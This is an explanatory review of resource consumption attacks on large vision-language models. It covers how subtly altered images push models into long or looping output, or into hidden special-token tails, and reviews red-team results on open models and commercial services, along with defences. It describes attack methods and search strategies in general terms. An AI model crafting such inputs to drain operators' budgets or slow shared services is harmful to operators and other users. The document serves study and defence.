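# Defences against resource consumption attacks on large vision-language models, and what red-teaming leaves untested

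## How an image can keep a model generating

A large vision-language model (LVLM) takes images or video as well as text and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and scanned documents, and answer questions about what a camera sees. The model generates its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes computing time and electricity. A caption normally needs a few dozen tokens, but an attacker who alters the image, often too slightly for a person to notice, can make the same model produce thousands. Researchers call an input made to force disproportionate computation a resource consumption attack. They also call it an energy-latency attack, sponge attack or verbose attack.

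### One request, from picture to last token

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a dog on a beach and types "Describe this picture." A typical LVLM handles this request with three parts in turn. An image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns them into lists of numbers, the visual features. A connecting module, often just a projection layer, converts those features into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then writes the text. *A Matter of Stages* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely studied open model that joins the CLIP image encoder to the Vicuna-7B language model and turns a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 visual tokens.

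The language model receives the visual tokens and the question's tokens as one sequence. For the dog photograph, 576 tokens come from the image and perhaps six from the question. The model uses both to compute every token of its answer, so a change in the pixels can shift the probability of any of those tokens, including the one that ends the answer.

The model then answers in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole sequence at once and produces the first token of the answer. It also stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each token at each layer of the network, in a store called the KV cache, because later steps will need them. In decoding, the model generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, and each step runs the network again, reads the cache and adds an entry to it. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) explains that computing power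 limits prefill, while memory limits decoding.

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the input and everything generated so far. One token, the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, stands for no word, and generating it ends the answer. *NICGSlowDown* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a short caption in which the probability of EOS is zero at the first four positions, 0.09 at the fifth and 0.91 at the sixth, where the caption ends.

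If the model does not generate an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, something outside the model has to end the answer. This is usually an output cap, the maximum number of tokens the operator allows per request. Output that continues until such a limit stops it is called unbounded generation.

### What each further token costs

Since every token takes another run of the network, the cost of an answer is a sum over its steps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, write it as

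$$C(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $c_t$ the cost of step $t$. The individual steps can grow dearer as the answer gets longer, because there is more in the cache to consult. As a simple model, let each step cost a fixed amount $a$ plus an amount $b$ for every token already in the cache, and let prefill leave $n$ tokens there. The total is then $aT + b\,(nT + T(T-1)/2)$. The last term grows with the square of the length, so a very long answer costs more than its length alone would suggest.

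In small models, measured energy use rises linearly with the number of output tokens. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) found this in vision-language models running on small local devices. For InternVL3-1B, each extra token took 0.68 joules, and decoding used 87 to 91 per cent of the energy. At that rate, a 40-token caption takes about 27 joules to decode and a 2,000-token caption about 1,360. *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026) found the same linear relationship in a text-only model with four billion parameters, at 1.32 joules per token.

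On a server, the imbalance shows in how busy each processor is. Sun and colleagues gave encoding, prefill and decoding one graphics processor (GPU) each and sent the system real users' conversations about images. In one test with the model Qwen3-VL, the decoding GPU was busy practically all the time, the prefill GPU 21.3 per cent of the time and the encoding GPU 6.7 per cent.

Processing the image can also take a lot of energy. Some models turn a larger image into more visual tokens. For one of these, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* reports that prefill takes 6 per cent of the energy for an image of 224 by 224 pixels and 54 per cent at 896 by 896. *RServe* (2025), which describes a serving system for such models, treats encoding high-resolution images and long videos as a serious bottleneck. An operator can check an image's size and shrink or reject it before the model processes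 it, but cannot know the length of the answer until the model has produced it.

The length of a caption is hard to predict. Chen and colleagues give the example of two photographs from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned images, with reference captions that need 2 and 37 decoding steps. Another photograph had one caption of 2 steps and another of 16. Because of this spread, they write, developers commonly set the maximum length well above what most captions need, to avoid cutting any off. An attacker can exploit the gap between the usual length and the maximum.

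### From sponge examples to slowed captions

The idea is older than LVLMs. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) searched for inputs that make a neural network use much more time and energy than other inputs of the same size. These inputs increased the number of tokens the network had to process and generate, or reduced the number of zeros that some chips skip to save work. On language models, they often raised energy use and delay by a factor of 30, and a 50-character text increased the response time of Microsoft's Azure translation service from one millisecond to six seconds.

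The effect was much weaker on vision models, and may be weaker still than the original paper suggests. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study that could not reproduce the first results and measured at most about 3 per cent more energy use on image classifiers. A small effect is unsurprising because a classifier returns only one label, so an attack cannot make its answer longer.

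In 2022, Chen and colleagues altered photographs to make four image-captioning models generate for longer. The changes were too small for people to notice, but they made the end-of-sequence (EOS) token less likely at each decoding step. The number of steps rose by up to 483.86 per cent, and delay rose by up to 290.40 per cent on a GPU and 198.76 per cent on a CPU. The paper's abstract gives 483.86 per cent as the rise in delay, which does not match its results, and the survey by Gu and colleagues repeats the error. The captioning models were small by present standards and used an older kind of text decoder, but like an LVLM, they stopped at EOS or at a preset maximum length.

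The confusion over that number affects how later work should be read. Researchers usually measure an attack by its amplification factor, which is the resource use of an attacked request divided by that of the same request without the attack. Resource use can be measured in tokens, seconds or joules, and these need not rise together. In the captioning experiments, the largest factor is 5.8 when measured in decoding steps and 3.9 when measured in GPU time.

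### Who attacks, and who pays

In an ordinary denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends so many requests, or such large ones, that the network or server cannot keep up. Operators respond with rate limits, filters and spare capacity. Gu and colleagues distinguish image attacks by how much work a single request causes. One well-formed image of normal size passes any filter that counts requests or bytes. The most similar older attack is probably the complexity attack, in which a short piece of text makes a pattern-matching program run an enormous search. An attacker could also send many images that each trigger heavy computation.

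The attacker's aim depends on where the model runs. On a public service, it may be to slow the service down or make it unavailable. On a phone or a battery-powered sensor, it may be to drain the battery, and where someone pays by the token, to run up the bill. Shumailov and colleagues add a more dangerous case, in which the attack delays a decision in a system such as a self-driving car, where a correct answer can come too late to be useful.

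Attackers also differ in what they can see. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's structure and weights and can calculate which pixel changes will produce the effect they want. Anyone who downloads an open model has this access to their own copy. With black-box access, the attacker sees only responses, but can learn a good deal from response times and token counts. Shumailov and colleagues also consider a blind attacker, who cannot probe the target and has to hope that an input built against another model works on it. Most of the published evidence comes from white-box work, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so we can infer little from it about commercial services whose weights are secret. Attackers may also know about the defence. An attack designed with the defence in mind is called adaptive, and it is a harder test of that defence than an attack by someone unaware of it.

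Operators can look for weaknesses by red-teaming, which means attacking their own system or a test copy of it. In *Resource Consumption Red-Teaming for Large Vision-Language Models*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with altered images on seven open models. The models' average answer lengths ranged from 34 to 197 tokens for clean images and were mostly about 2,000 tokens for altered ones.

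Under pay-per-token pricing, the account holder pays for the extra output tokens. Commercial providers charge more for output than for input. In the price list that Zhang and colleagues compiled in early 2026, an output token cost between three and a little over eight times as much as an input token. An attacker who uses his own account pays for the extra tokens himself, which is some deterrent. But if he uploads the image to a shop or news site that forwards it to a model for captioning, the site's owner pays. A provider that sells flat-rate subscriptions or offers free access bears the cost itself. Zhang and colleagues also mention that a dishonest provider could encourage long-winded answers in order to charge for them.

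On a shared server, a very long answer can slow down other users' requests as well as cost money. Several requests run on the same GPU at once, and each keeps its KV cache in the same memory until its answer ends. A very long answer therefore holds memory and computing time that other requests are waiting for. The other users may notice only that the service has become slow. The attacker's request can look normal, because the answer can still be correct.

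### Needless length and endless loops

Zhang and colleagues classify overlong answers by whether the text still serves the task and whether it is still progressing towards an end. In overthinking, it does both. The model describes the dog, then the sand, then the light on the water and the probable time of day. These details are relevant but mostly useless, and the model eventually produces EOS as usual. In unbounded drift, the output no longer serves the task or no longer progresses towards a normal end. Typically, the model repeats a word or a sentence until an external limit cuts it off.

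Length alone does not distinguish overthinking from drift. An answer can also begin as one and turn into the other, in which case Zhang and colleagues classify it by what mainly prolongs it. That judgement can be disputed. They count Verbose Images, a 2024 attack on several LVLMs, as overthinking, but Gu and colleagues describe the answers it provokes as long and repetitive, which sounds at least partly like drift.

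The division is still useful because it affects what a defence can detect. Software can look for the repeated phrases in a loop, but a rambling, relevant description has no such sign and looks just like the answer to a user who asked for every detail.

### Where a defence can act

An operator can intervene at four points as a request is processed. The first is the input, where the operator can inspect the image, or compress or otherwise alter it, before it reaches the encoder. This helps only if the attack is in the image. Gu and colleagues describe attacks that tamper with the training data or the weights instead, in which case the image may contain nothing suspicious.

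The operator can also make the model harder to push into a long answer, by retraining it or by adjusting how it picks the next token. Either change applies to everybody's requests and may alter ordinary answers too. The benign cost of a defence is the harm it does to ordinary answers, whether they are changed, cut short or refused.

Capping the number of output tokens per request limits decoding without requiring a judgement about whether the image is malicious, because each generated token takes one step. The cap does not limit prefill, which finishes before decoding begins, and a large image can make prefill a substantial part of the computation. It also cuts off honest users who need a long answer.

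Finally, the operator can adjust how the shared service schedules requests and divides memory and computing time among users. This matters even when the other defences work as intended, because a hundred requests that each stop just short of the cap can still fill a server, and a control that checks each request separately won't flag any of them.

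## Red-team experiments on open models and commercial services

How much disruption to ordinary users an operator should accept from a defence depends on how much damage an altered image can do. Researchers generally measure this damage by comparing the length of a model's answers to the same question about ordinary photographs and altered versions of them. The altered versions produce answers ranging from barely longer than usual to more than 120 times as long. Much of this variation comes from differences between experiments in the output cap, the usual length of the model's answers, how far the researchers let the image change and how much of the model they could see.

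### Full access to open models

Three later teams compare their attacks with one called Verbose Images. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested it on four open models with white-box access in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*. (They are not the Gao and colleagues who red-teamed seven models in 2025.) The altered pixels made the end-of-sequence (EOS) token less likely and word choice less predictable. No pixel value moved by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change the team considers imperceptible. The models captioned 1,000 photographs from MS-COCO and 1,000 from ImageNet, another standard image collection, under a cap of 512 tokens. Captions of the altered photographs were on average 7.87 times as long as those of the originals on MS-COCO and 8.56 times as long on ImageNet.

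The increase varied widely between models. On MS-COCO, BLIP's output grew from 10 tokens to 319, about 32 times its usual length, while InstructBLIP's grew from 64 to 140, little more than double. The figure of 7.87 is the four models' average output length on altered images divided by their average on clean images, so models that normally produce longer outputs count for more. Averaging the four models' separate factors gives about 17.

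For three of the models, response time and energy use rose slightly less than output length. BLIP was the exception, with energy use rising 43-fold and response time 24-fold. Random noise had almost no effect on length, time or energy, and BLIP's captions stayed at 10 tokens under it. The harm therefore comes from a particular pattern of changes to the image, not from image degradation in general.

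The longer captions were also much less accurate. The share of objects BLIP named that were not in the picture rose from 11 per cent with clean MS-COCO photographs to 80 per cent with altered ones. Such captions are of little use for the task, which is another reason to doubt that Verbose Images should be classed as overthinking, as it is in the survey by Zhang and colleagues.

Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words*, criticise this approach because making EOS less likely gives an attacker little control over how long the answer becomes. Their own attack targets the answer's length directly. They call it grey-box because the attacker needs the weights of the image encoder and the connecting module but not those of the language model. Needing fewer weights makes the attack easier on an open model, but it helps little against a commercial service that also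 keeps its encoder secret.

The team altered 100 MS-COCO photographs, with the same limit of 8 on each pixel, and capped output at 1,024 tokens. Every altered photograph made BLIP-2, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL reach the cap, and 99 of the 100 made InstructBLIP write more than 1,000 tokens. Lowering the pixel limit from 8 to 2 weakened the attack, reducing the average output in the team's test from 1,014 tokens to 380.

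### How the cap shapes the result

The amplification factors in this experiment were 121.90 for BLIP-2, 87.19 for InstructBLIP, 9.44 for LLaVA-1.5 and 6.48 for Qwen2-VL. BLIP-2 and Qwen2-VL both ran to the same 1,024-token limit every time, and their factors are that limit divided by the length of their normal answers, 8.4 tokens for BLIP-2 and 158 for Qwen2-VL. The 19-fold difference between their factors therefore does not mean that BLIP-2 is 19 times as vulnerable.

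The same arithmetic applies to any attack measured in output tokens. If $M$ is the output cap and $L$ the average length of a clean answer, the average amplification factor $A$ has a ceiling:

$$A \le \frac{M}{L}$$

An attack that always reaches the cap has this factor, whatever the model. Under the 512-token cap of the Verbose Images tests, BLIP-2 could not have exceeded a factor of 58, so a higher cap explains some of its rise from 26 in those tests to 122 a year later. Comparing the number of extra tokens is fairer. BLIP-2 produced 1,016 more tokens than usual and Qwen2-VL 866 more, which is not a large difference.

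An operator can also use the output cap to calculate how much an attack could lengthen responses. If a service's normal answers run to 400 tokens and its cap is 1,000, an attack can increase output tokens per request by at most a factor of 2.5. For a captioning service with the same cap but normal answers of ten tokens, the factor could reach 100.

### RECITE's loops and its headline figures

Gao and colleagues red-teamed seven open models with RECITE, a white-box attack that alters an image to make the model keep repeating one word or one sentence. LingoLoop, another attack from 2025, also tries to trap models in loops. They altered 50 ImageNet photographs, five from each of ten categories, and first checked each one with answers limited to 500 tokens. Averaged across the seven models, the attack succeeded with 94 per cent of the images when the target was a repeated word and 46 per cent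 when it was a repeated sentence. The rates were lowest for LLaVA-13B, at 78 and 16 per cent.

The average lengths of about 2,000 tokens seem to leave out the images that failed this check. For repeated sentences on LLaVA-13B, 84 per cent of the images failed. If those answers stopped before 500 tokens, the average over all the images could not be higher than about 750, but the paper gives 1,427. An operator estimating the resources a typical attacked request uses therefore needs both the lengths and the success rates.

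The longest answers Gao and colleagues record have 2,048 tokens, though they describe the output as unbounded and even infinite. Four of the seven models had a context window (the most text a model can handle at once) of about that size, so they had no room to continue. The three Qwen models had room for about 32,000 tokens, but the tests stopped them at 2,048.

Another experiment gives reason to doubt that such answers would go on for ever. *Hidden Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested its own attack with the cap raised from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. On Qwen2.5-VL the average answer grew from 1,543 to 2,365 tokens, but the share that reached the cap fell from 72 to 52 per cent. Apparently more than a quarter of the answers still running at 2,048 tokens ended by themselves before 4,096. The share also fell on the other two models, from 84 to 70 per cent and from 68 to 63 per cent.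 The paper nevertheless describes the effect as a loop that only an external limit can stop, which is true of many of the answers but not all.

RECITE's abstract claims that the attack raises response latency by a factor of more than 26 and increases both GPU use and memory use by 20 per cent. The paper's own measurements on three models, given below with the length factors for repeated words, do not support this claim.

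| Model | Length, factor | Time, factor | GPU use, clean to altered | Memory use, clean to altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32 | 31 | 47.5% to 57.5% | 49.3% to 49.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51 | 55 | 93.3% to 97.9% | 87.3% to 96.0% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 52 | 6 | 93.1% to 96.5% | 86.1% to 95.7% |

None of the time factors is close to 26. The number probably refers to output length, because Gao and colleagues use it that way in the introduction, where they apply the 20 per cent to latency. GPU and memory use rose by between 0.4 and 10 percentage points. Only the rise in GPU use on the Qwen model, about a fifth of its starting value, can be read as 20 per cent.

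InstructBLIP's result is odd in another way, since its answers became 52 times as long but took only 6 times as long to produce. Even for a clean photograph, InstructBLIP took about a hundred times as long to produce 39 tokens as LLaVA took to produce 40. A large fixed delay in the set-up would explain both facts, but the paper does not mention one.

GPU utilisation rose only slightly because LLaVA already kept the GPU 93 per cent busy during an ordinary request, but under attack the GPU stayed busy for 55 times as long. Processor time per request is therefore the useful measure for an operator here, since an attack can go unnoticed in the utilisation percentage.

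With access to the weights, Gao and colleagues also needed only 15 to 61 seconds to make each image, depending on the model. They asked 40 people to pick the most suspicious of three images: one altered by RECITE, one with random noise and one compressed. Participants chose the RECITE image only about 7 per cent of the time. The team writes that it attacked no production systems, though an appendix shows the altered images causing loops in models hosted on Hugging Face Spaces, a public site for demonstrations. The appendix gives example outputs but no success rates, so it shows little more than that these loops can happen on a hosted model.

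### Answers with an invisible ending

Zhang and colleagues designed Hidden Tail to be less obvious to users than an attack that produces 2,000 tokens of the same word. The model gives a normal answer and then continues with special tokens, which are markers like EOS that don't stand for words. Serving software usually removes these markers before displaying the text, so the user sees a sensible answer that arrives late and may well blame the network. If the provider bills by the generated token, the account holder also pays for the hidden tokens.

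In this scenario, the attacker posts the altered picture on a public website, and someone else's application finds it and passes it to a model, so the attacker cannot know what question will accompany it. To imitate this, the team took ten MS-COCO photographs with 60 questions each. For each photograph, they used 40 questions to make the altered image and the other 20 to test it. They had white-box access to three models and set the cap at 2,048 tokens.

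On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average answer grew from 80 tokens to 1,543, of which a user would see 160. On MiMo-VL-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, the average grew from 324 to 1,831, with 468 visible. On Gemma3-4B, it grew from 212 to 1,495, with 298 visible. Response time rose by factors of 18, 5.7 and 7 respectively, almost the same as the increases in length.

The disguise worked better on some models than on others. GPT-4.1-mini graded the visible text from 1 to 5. Qwen's grade hardly changed, but MiMo's fell from 4.67 to 4.29 and Gemma's from 4.09 to 3.68. The visible part of Qwen's answers was twice as long as its clean answers. That would not look suspicious in a single reply, but an operator who tracks average lengths might notice it.

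The scenario is less alarming than it sounds because the attack needs a fairly strong change to the image. The main tests limited the change to 64 out of 255, against 8 for Verbose Images. The two limits are not exactly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues apply theirs after the model's software has preprocessed the picture. Their example images also look only mildly altered. At a limit of 8, no answers reached the cap on Qwen or Gemma, and only 1 per cent did on MiMo.

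The images made for Qwen2.5-VL-7B also did not push any answer to the cap on the five other models the team tested, including the 3B and 32B versions of the same model. An attacker who posts such images across the web must therefore guess which model will process them and must have its weights. This is plausible against a company that runs a popular open model unchanged, but much less so against a service with secret weights.

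### Attacks that see only the answer

An attacker without the weights can still learn by trial and error. VLMInferSlow, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2025, doesn't need the model's internals, but it does need the model's text output and the scores the model assigns to possible tokens. Its effect in later comparisons is modest. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on their three models, answers became between 1.4 and 2.1 times as long, and none reached the cap on Qwen or Gemma.

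Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoPatch*, also removed the attacker's access to scores. Their attacker sends an image with a fixed question and learns only the length of the finished answer. The attack alters small patches covering at most 5 per cent of the image, instead of spreading faint changes across all of it. Xing and colleagues concede that a person may notice these patches. They tested four open models with 1,000 photographs from each of three collections. They capped answers at 512 tokens for BLIP-Large and 1,024 for the others, and applied no control on repetition. The MS-COCO results are below, with clean lengths calculated from the percentages in the paper.

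| Model | Tokens, clean to altered | Rise in length | Rise in time | Rise in GPU energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-Large | 23 to 30 | 48% | 48% | 41% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 128 to 185 | 45% | 47% | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 403 to 938 | 133% | 142% | 130% |
| InternVL3-8B | 244 to 1,022 | 320% | 293% | 250% |

The time factors range from about 1.5 to 3.9. BLIP-Large's row is inconsistent, because a change from 23 to 30 tokens is a rise of about 32 per cent, not 48. This model's output length rose by 41 per cent on ImageNet and 42 per cent on Flickr30K, the third collection, so the error does not change the overall pattern.

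The 1,024-token cap again limits how large an increase the experiments could measure. InternVL3 averaged 1,022 tokens under attack and might have written more without the cap. Qwen3-VL normally writes 403 tokens, so no attack could have lengthened its output by more than a factor of 2.5, and ChronoPatch reached 2.3. This black-box attack came about as close to the limit on a recent model as white-box attacks did on older ones.

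Only some of the long answers were repetitive. Xing and colleagues measured repetition with Rep-4, the share of four-token sequences in an answer that repeat earlier ones. It rose from 8 to 66 per cent on InternVL3 and from under 1 to 30 per cent on Qwen3-VL. On BLIP-Large and LLaVA it stayed below 3 per cent, though their answers grew by almost half. Software that looks for repeated phrases would have flagged little in those two models' answers.

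With this restricted access, the attack can require many queries. The search could use up to 50,000 for one photograph, plus more to make the patches fainter, but it often needed far fewer. For Qwen3-VL-8B, images reached the cap after about 800 queries on average. An undirected random search reached the cap for 63 per cent of the photographs, compared with 96 per cent for the full method, so an attacker would not need to be especially sophisticated.

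Larger models took longer to push to the cap. Xing and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3-VL with a budget of 500 queries per image. The attack succeeded on 92 per cent of images for the 2-billion-parameter version, 82 per cent at 4 billion, 69 per cent at 8 billion and 36 per cent at 32 billion. Given more queries, the largest version still produced answers 110 per cent longer than normal. Larger size apparently delays and somewhat weakens the attack but does not prevent it.

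### One attack, very different results

ChronoPatch slowed the models more than the white-box Verbose Images did in seven of the eight comparisons that Xing and colleagues made. This is surprising, since the white-box attacker knows so much more. The explanation probably lies in the rules of the comparison. Xing and colleagues confined all the attacks to the same small area of the picture, while Gao, Bai and colleagues designed Verbose Images to alter every pixel. Results for this one attack vary enormously from paper to paper:

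| Model | Test by | Cap | Tokens, clean to altered | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | Gao and colleagues | 512 | 10 to 319 | 32 |
| BLIP-Large | Xing and colleagues | 512 | 22 to 23 | 1.04 |
| InstructBLIP | Gao and colleagues | 512 | 64 to 140 | 2.2 |
| InstructBLIP | Luo and colleagues | 1,024 | 12 to 1,004 | 86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Luo and colleagues | 1,024 | 108 to 519 | 4.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Xing and colleagues | 1,024 | 128 to 202 | 1.6 |

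InstructBLIP's results depend heavily on the test settings. It resisted the attack best in the original test, but wrote about 1,000 tokens almost every time in the later one. For the later test, Luo and colleagues gave the attack five times as many rounds to improve the image, doubled the output cap and had the model always choose its most likely next token, whereas the original test let it choose partly at random. The clean answers also differed in length, with 64 tokens in one test and 12 in the other, which by itself changes the factor by which the attack lengthens answers fivefold.

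Sampling tokens at random seems to weaken some attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested Hidden Tail with and without random sampling. With it, the share of answers that reached the length cap fell from 72 to 45 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL and from 84 to 68 per cent on MiMo-VL, but only from 68 to 64 per cent on Gemma3. Many of the strongest results in this literature come from tests without random sampling, so the attacks may be less effective against a service that uses it.

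Gu and colleagues warn in their survey that published results on latency attacks are often not comparable, because researchers use different measures. These tests suggest that a shared measure would not be enough, since the same attack on the same model, measured in the same unit, can give a factor of 2 or 86. Gu and colleagues also do not call such results the worst case, because they reserve that term for a proven maximum. An experiment only finds an input that uses a lot of resources, and a more patient attacker may find one that uses more. A defender who tests a model once and measures a factor of 2 therefore learns very little about how safe it is.

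### Three commercial services

Xing and colleagues also tried ChronoPatch on three commercial services, with at most 500 queries to each. They compared altered and clean images in randomly ordered pairs with the same question and settings. With the altered images, answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 were 81.5 per cent longer and took 2.25 times as long to arrive. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the figures were 42.4 per cent and 1.82 times, and for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 they were 37.6 per cent and 2.29 times.

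If the result holds up, keeping the weights secret is not enough to protect a service from this kind of attack, because an outsider with an ordinary account can use a few hundred requests to find an image that makes the service produce longer responses.

The experiment provides limited evidence, however. The paper does not report the number of images, the output cap or how much the results varied. The number of images was probably small, because the team had a budget of 500 queries for each service, and one image on Qwen3-VL-8B needed about 800 to reach the cap. Unlike the tests on the open models, the experiment also had no control with random noise or compression. Some of the rise could therefore come from adding any visible patch, because the model may mention the patch in its description.

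The delays are hard to interpret too. On most of the open models, response time and answer length rose at about the same rate, but on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers grew by 38 per cent while the delay more than doubled. The delay a customer measures also includes network time and any queue at the provider, and some services do work that does not appear in the answer. Xing and colleagues do not explain the gap, and without the provider's records an outsider cannot tell how much extra computing the attack caused.

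These results do not establish that commercial services are better protected than open models. The services' answers became at most 1.8 times as long, while some white-box attacks on open models made answers more than 50 times as long. Providers' filters may have weakened the attack, but the smaller effect could equally come from larger models, longer normal answers, a lower cap or the small query budget. LLaVA, which had no defence, gave answers only 45 per cent longer under the same attack. All three providers have since released newer models, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on them.

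The result is fairly weak as an attack on a provider's budget. If all 500 queries went into finding one image for GPT-5, the search alone would produce at least 500 normal answers' worth of output, which the attacker pays for if the account is his. Each later use of the image adds about 0.8 of a normal answer, so about 600 more requests would have to include it before the extra output matched the output from the search. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 1,300 requests would be needed.

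The attack makes more sense if other people's requests carry the image, as in the Hidden Tail scenario. Xing and colleagues suggest that an attacker could reuse an image, but only under matching conditions, and they kept the question fixed throughout. Hidden Tail works with questions the attacker has never seen, but the attacker needs the model's weights to make the image. An image that worked with any question and could be made without the weights would be a more serious threat, but neither experiment shows that one exists.

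A request that uses more resources does not necessarily cause an outage. Gu and colleagues point out that this depends on how much spare capacity the system has, whether a cap or timeout cuts the request short, whether delays build up in a queue, and what other users share. An answer that takes twice as long may do no harm on a lightly loaded server but could cause missed deadlines on one that is already full. Xing and colleagues tested their open models with one request at a time on a dedicated GPU, so their figures measure the effect on individual requests, not on a whole service.

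### Prompts, robots and video

In *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization*, Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2026) alter the image and the question together, as Xing and colleagues describe. This suits an attacker who sends the request himself, but is no use to one who leaves an image on a website, because a stranger will write the question.

*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (Han, Wu and Chen, 2026) uses text in the scene a robot looks at to make the model reason at excessive length. The attacker does not need to modify the image file. As with a self-driving car, the harm is a late decision rather than a higher bill, so the maximum tolerable delay matters more than the average amplification factor. That delay may be far shorter than the time a model takes to reach a 1,024-token cap.

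All the image experiments above used still photographs. VidDoS applies the idea to models that take video. Researchers who count only output tokens for these models will miss the considerable computation needed to encode a long clip.

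## Why a model in a loop does not stop by itself

Many of the altered images described above make a model repeat itself until it reaches the output cap. Filtering the image should be enough to prevent such a loop if the image keeps it going, but the operator may also have to act during generation if the model's own repeated text does. Experiments on LVLMs suggest that the repeated text plays a large part in sustaining the loop, and older work on text models helps explain why.

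### Loops without an altered image

Gao and colleagues, who developed RECITE, checked whether their seven models would loop if the repetition came from the prompt instead of the image. They took the opening of a model's normal answer, repeated either its last word or the whole passage, and added the result to the user's question. These are the shares of requests that led to a loop:

| Model | Word, 3 times | Word, 10 times | Sentence, 3 times | Sentence, 10 times |
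|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 82% | 100% | 38% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88% | 100% | 14% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 74% | 100% | 12% | 94% |
| LLaVA-7B | 16% | 100% | 52% | 100% |
| LLaVA-13B | 10% | 90% | 32% | 72% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 46% | 86% | 12% | 76% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 16% | 50% | 4% | 24% |

With ten repetitions of a word, 50 to 100 per cent of requests looped, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently safer. The 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA and InstructBLIP looped less than the 7-billion ones, but with ten repeated sentences the largest Qwen model looped more than the two smaller ones.

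The test probably overstates the weakness. A prompt that ends in ten copies of a word can look like a request for more of the same, and the team reports no comparison with added text that did not repeat.

Even so, it helps to explain a result from the image attack. Gao and colleagues altered images to make models produce ten copies of a sentence. On five of the seven models, this worked for at most 14 per cent of the images. When the prompt already contained ten copies, the same five models looped 68 to 100 per cent of the time. An attacker's main difficulty seems to be getting the model to produce the first few repetitions.

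### How long loops last

Gao and colleagues also let answers that had reached 500 tokens continue up to a limit of 2,048. When the attack aimed to make the model repeat a word, 93 to 100 per cent of these answers reached the limit on every model. When it aimed to make the model repeat a sentence, at least 83 per cent did so on six of the models.

LLaVA-13B was the exception. When the attack aimed at three repetitions, 44 per cent of the model's sentence loops lasted, compared with 50 per cent at five and 100 per cent at ten. These percentages appear to be based on about seven, eight and two images respectively, because the attack had worked on so few of the 50. The two lower percentages could be due to chance, and the 100 per cent is even less reliable.

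In *LingoLoop Attack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let loops run much longer. They altered 100 MS-COCO photographs so that Qwen2.5-VL-3B always reached a cap of 2,048 tokens, then ran it on the same images under higher caps. The average answer grew to 7,246 tokens under a cap of 8K, 13,163 under 16K and 23,845 under 32K, compared with 68 for clean photographs. On ImageNet, the 32K result was 367 times the clean length, the figure given in the paper's abstract.

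Some of these loops did end. The average answer filled the whole 2,048-token cap but only about three-quarters of the 32K cap. As with Hidden Tail, "endless" is too strong, though an answer that stops by itself after 20,000 tokens is still a problem for an operator.

The length of the answer also depended on the question. Fu and colleagues made the images for the question "What is shown in this image?" When they reworded the request for a description, the average answer fell from 2,048 tokens to between 550 and 611. General-knowledge questions unrelated to the picture, such as which ocean is the largest, got answers of 129 to 209 tokens, compared with 10 to 52 with clean images. The altered image therefore makes a loop likely but not certain.

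### Why the repeated word keeps winning

Gao and colleagues recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens while RECITE's images kept models in a loop. The repeated token was the most likely choice at every step. As the loop continued, its probability tended to rise, and the second most likely token fell further behind. The team shows this in charts, so the numbers below are invented to illustrate the effect.

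A model first gives each token $i$ a score $z_i$. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, and a higher $T$ makes the choice of token more random. Suppose the model is repeating "flowers" and only three tokens have any real chance of coming next.

| Stage | Token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 1.5 |
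|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | flowers | 4 | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Early | flower | 3 | 24.5% | 28.9% |
| Early | EOS | 2 | 9.0% | 14.8% |
| Late | flowers | 14 | 99.97% | 99.49% |
| Late | flower | 6 | 0.03% | 0.48% |
| Late | EOS | 2 | 0.0006% | 0.03% |

At a temperature of 1, if the early scores stayed the same, the answer would end within 25 tokens about nine times in ten. With the late scores, it would have about a 1 per cent chance of ending within the next 2,000. The score of EOS is the same in both cases, but its probability is much lower in the second because the score of "flowers" has risen.

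Raising the temperature to 1.5 barely changes any single step late in the loop, but over 2,000 steps the small chances of sampling another token add up, and about half the answers would end. Gao and colleagues therefore slightly overstate how hard this is when they describe sampling another token as nearly impossible. But the higher temperature would also make other users' answers more random. If a model always picks the most likely token, temperature has no effect, because dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change their order.

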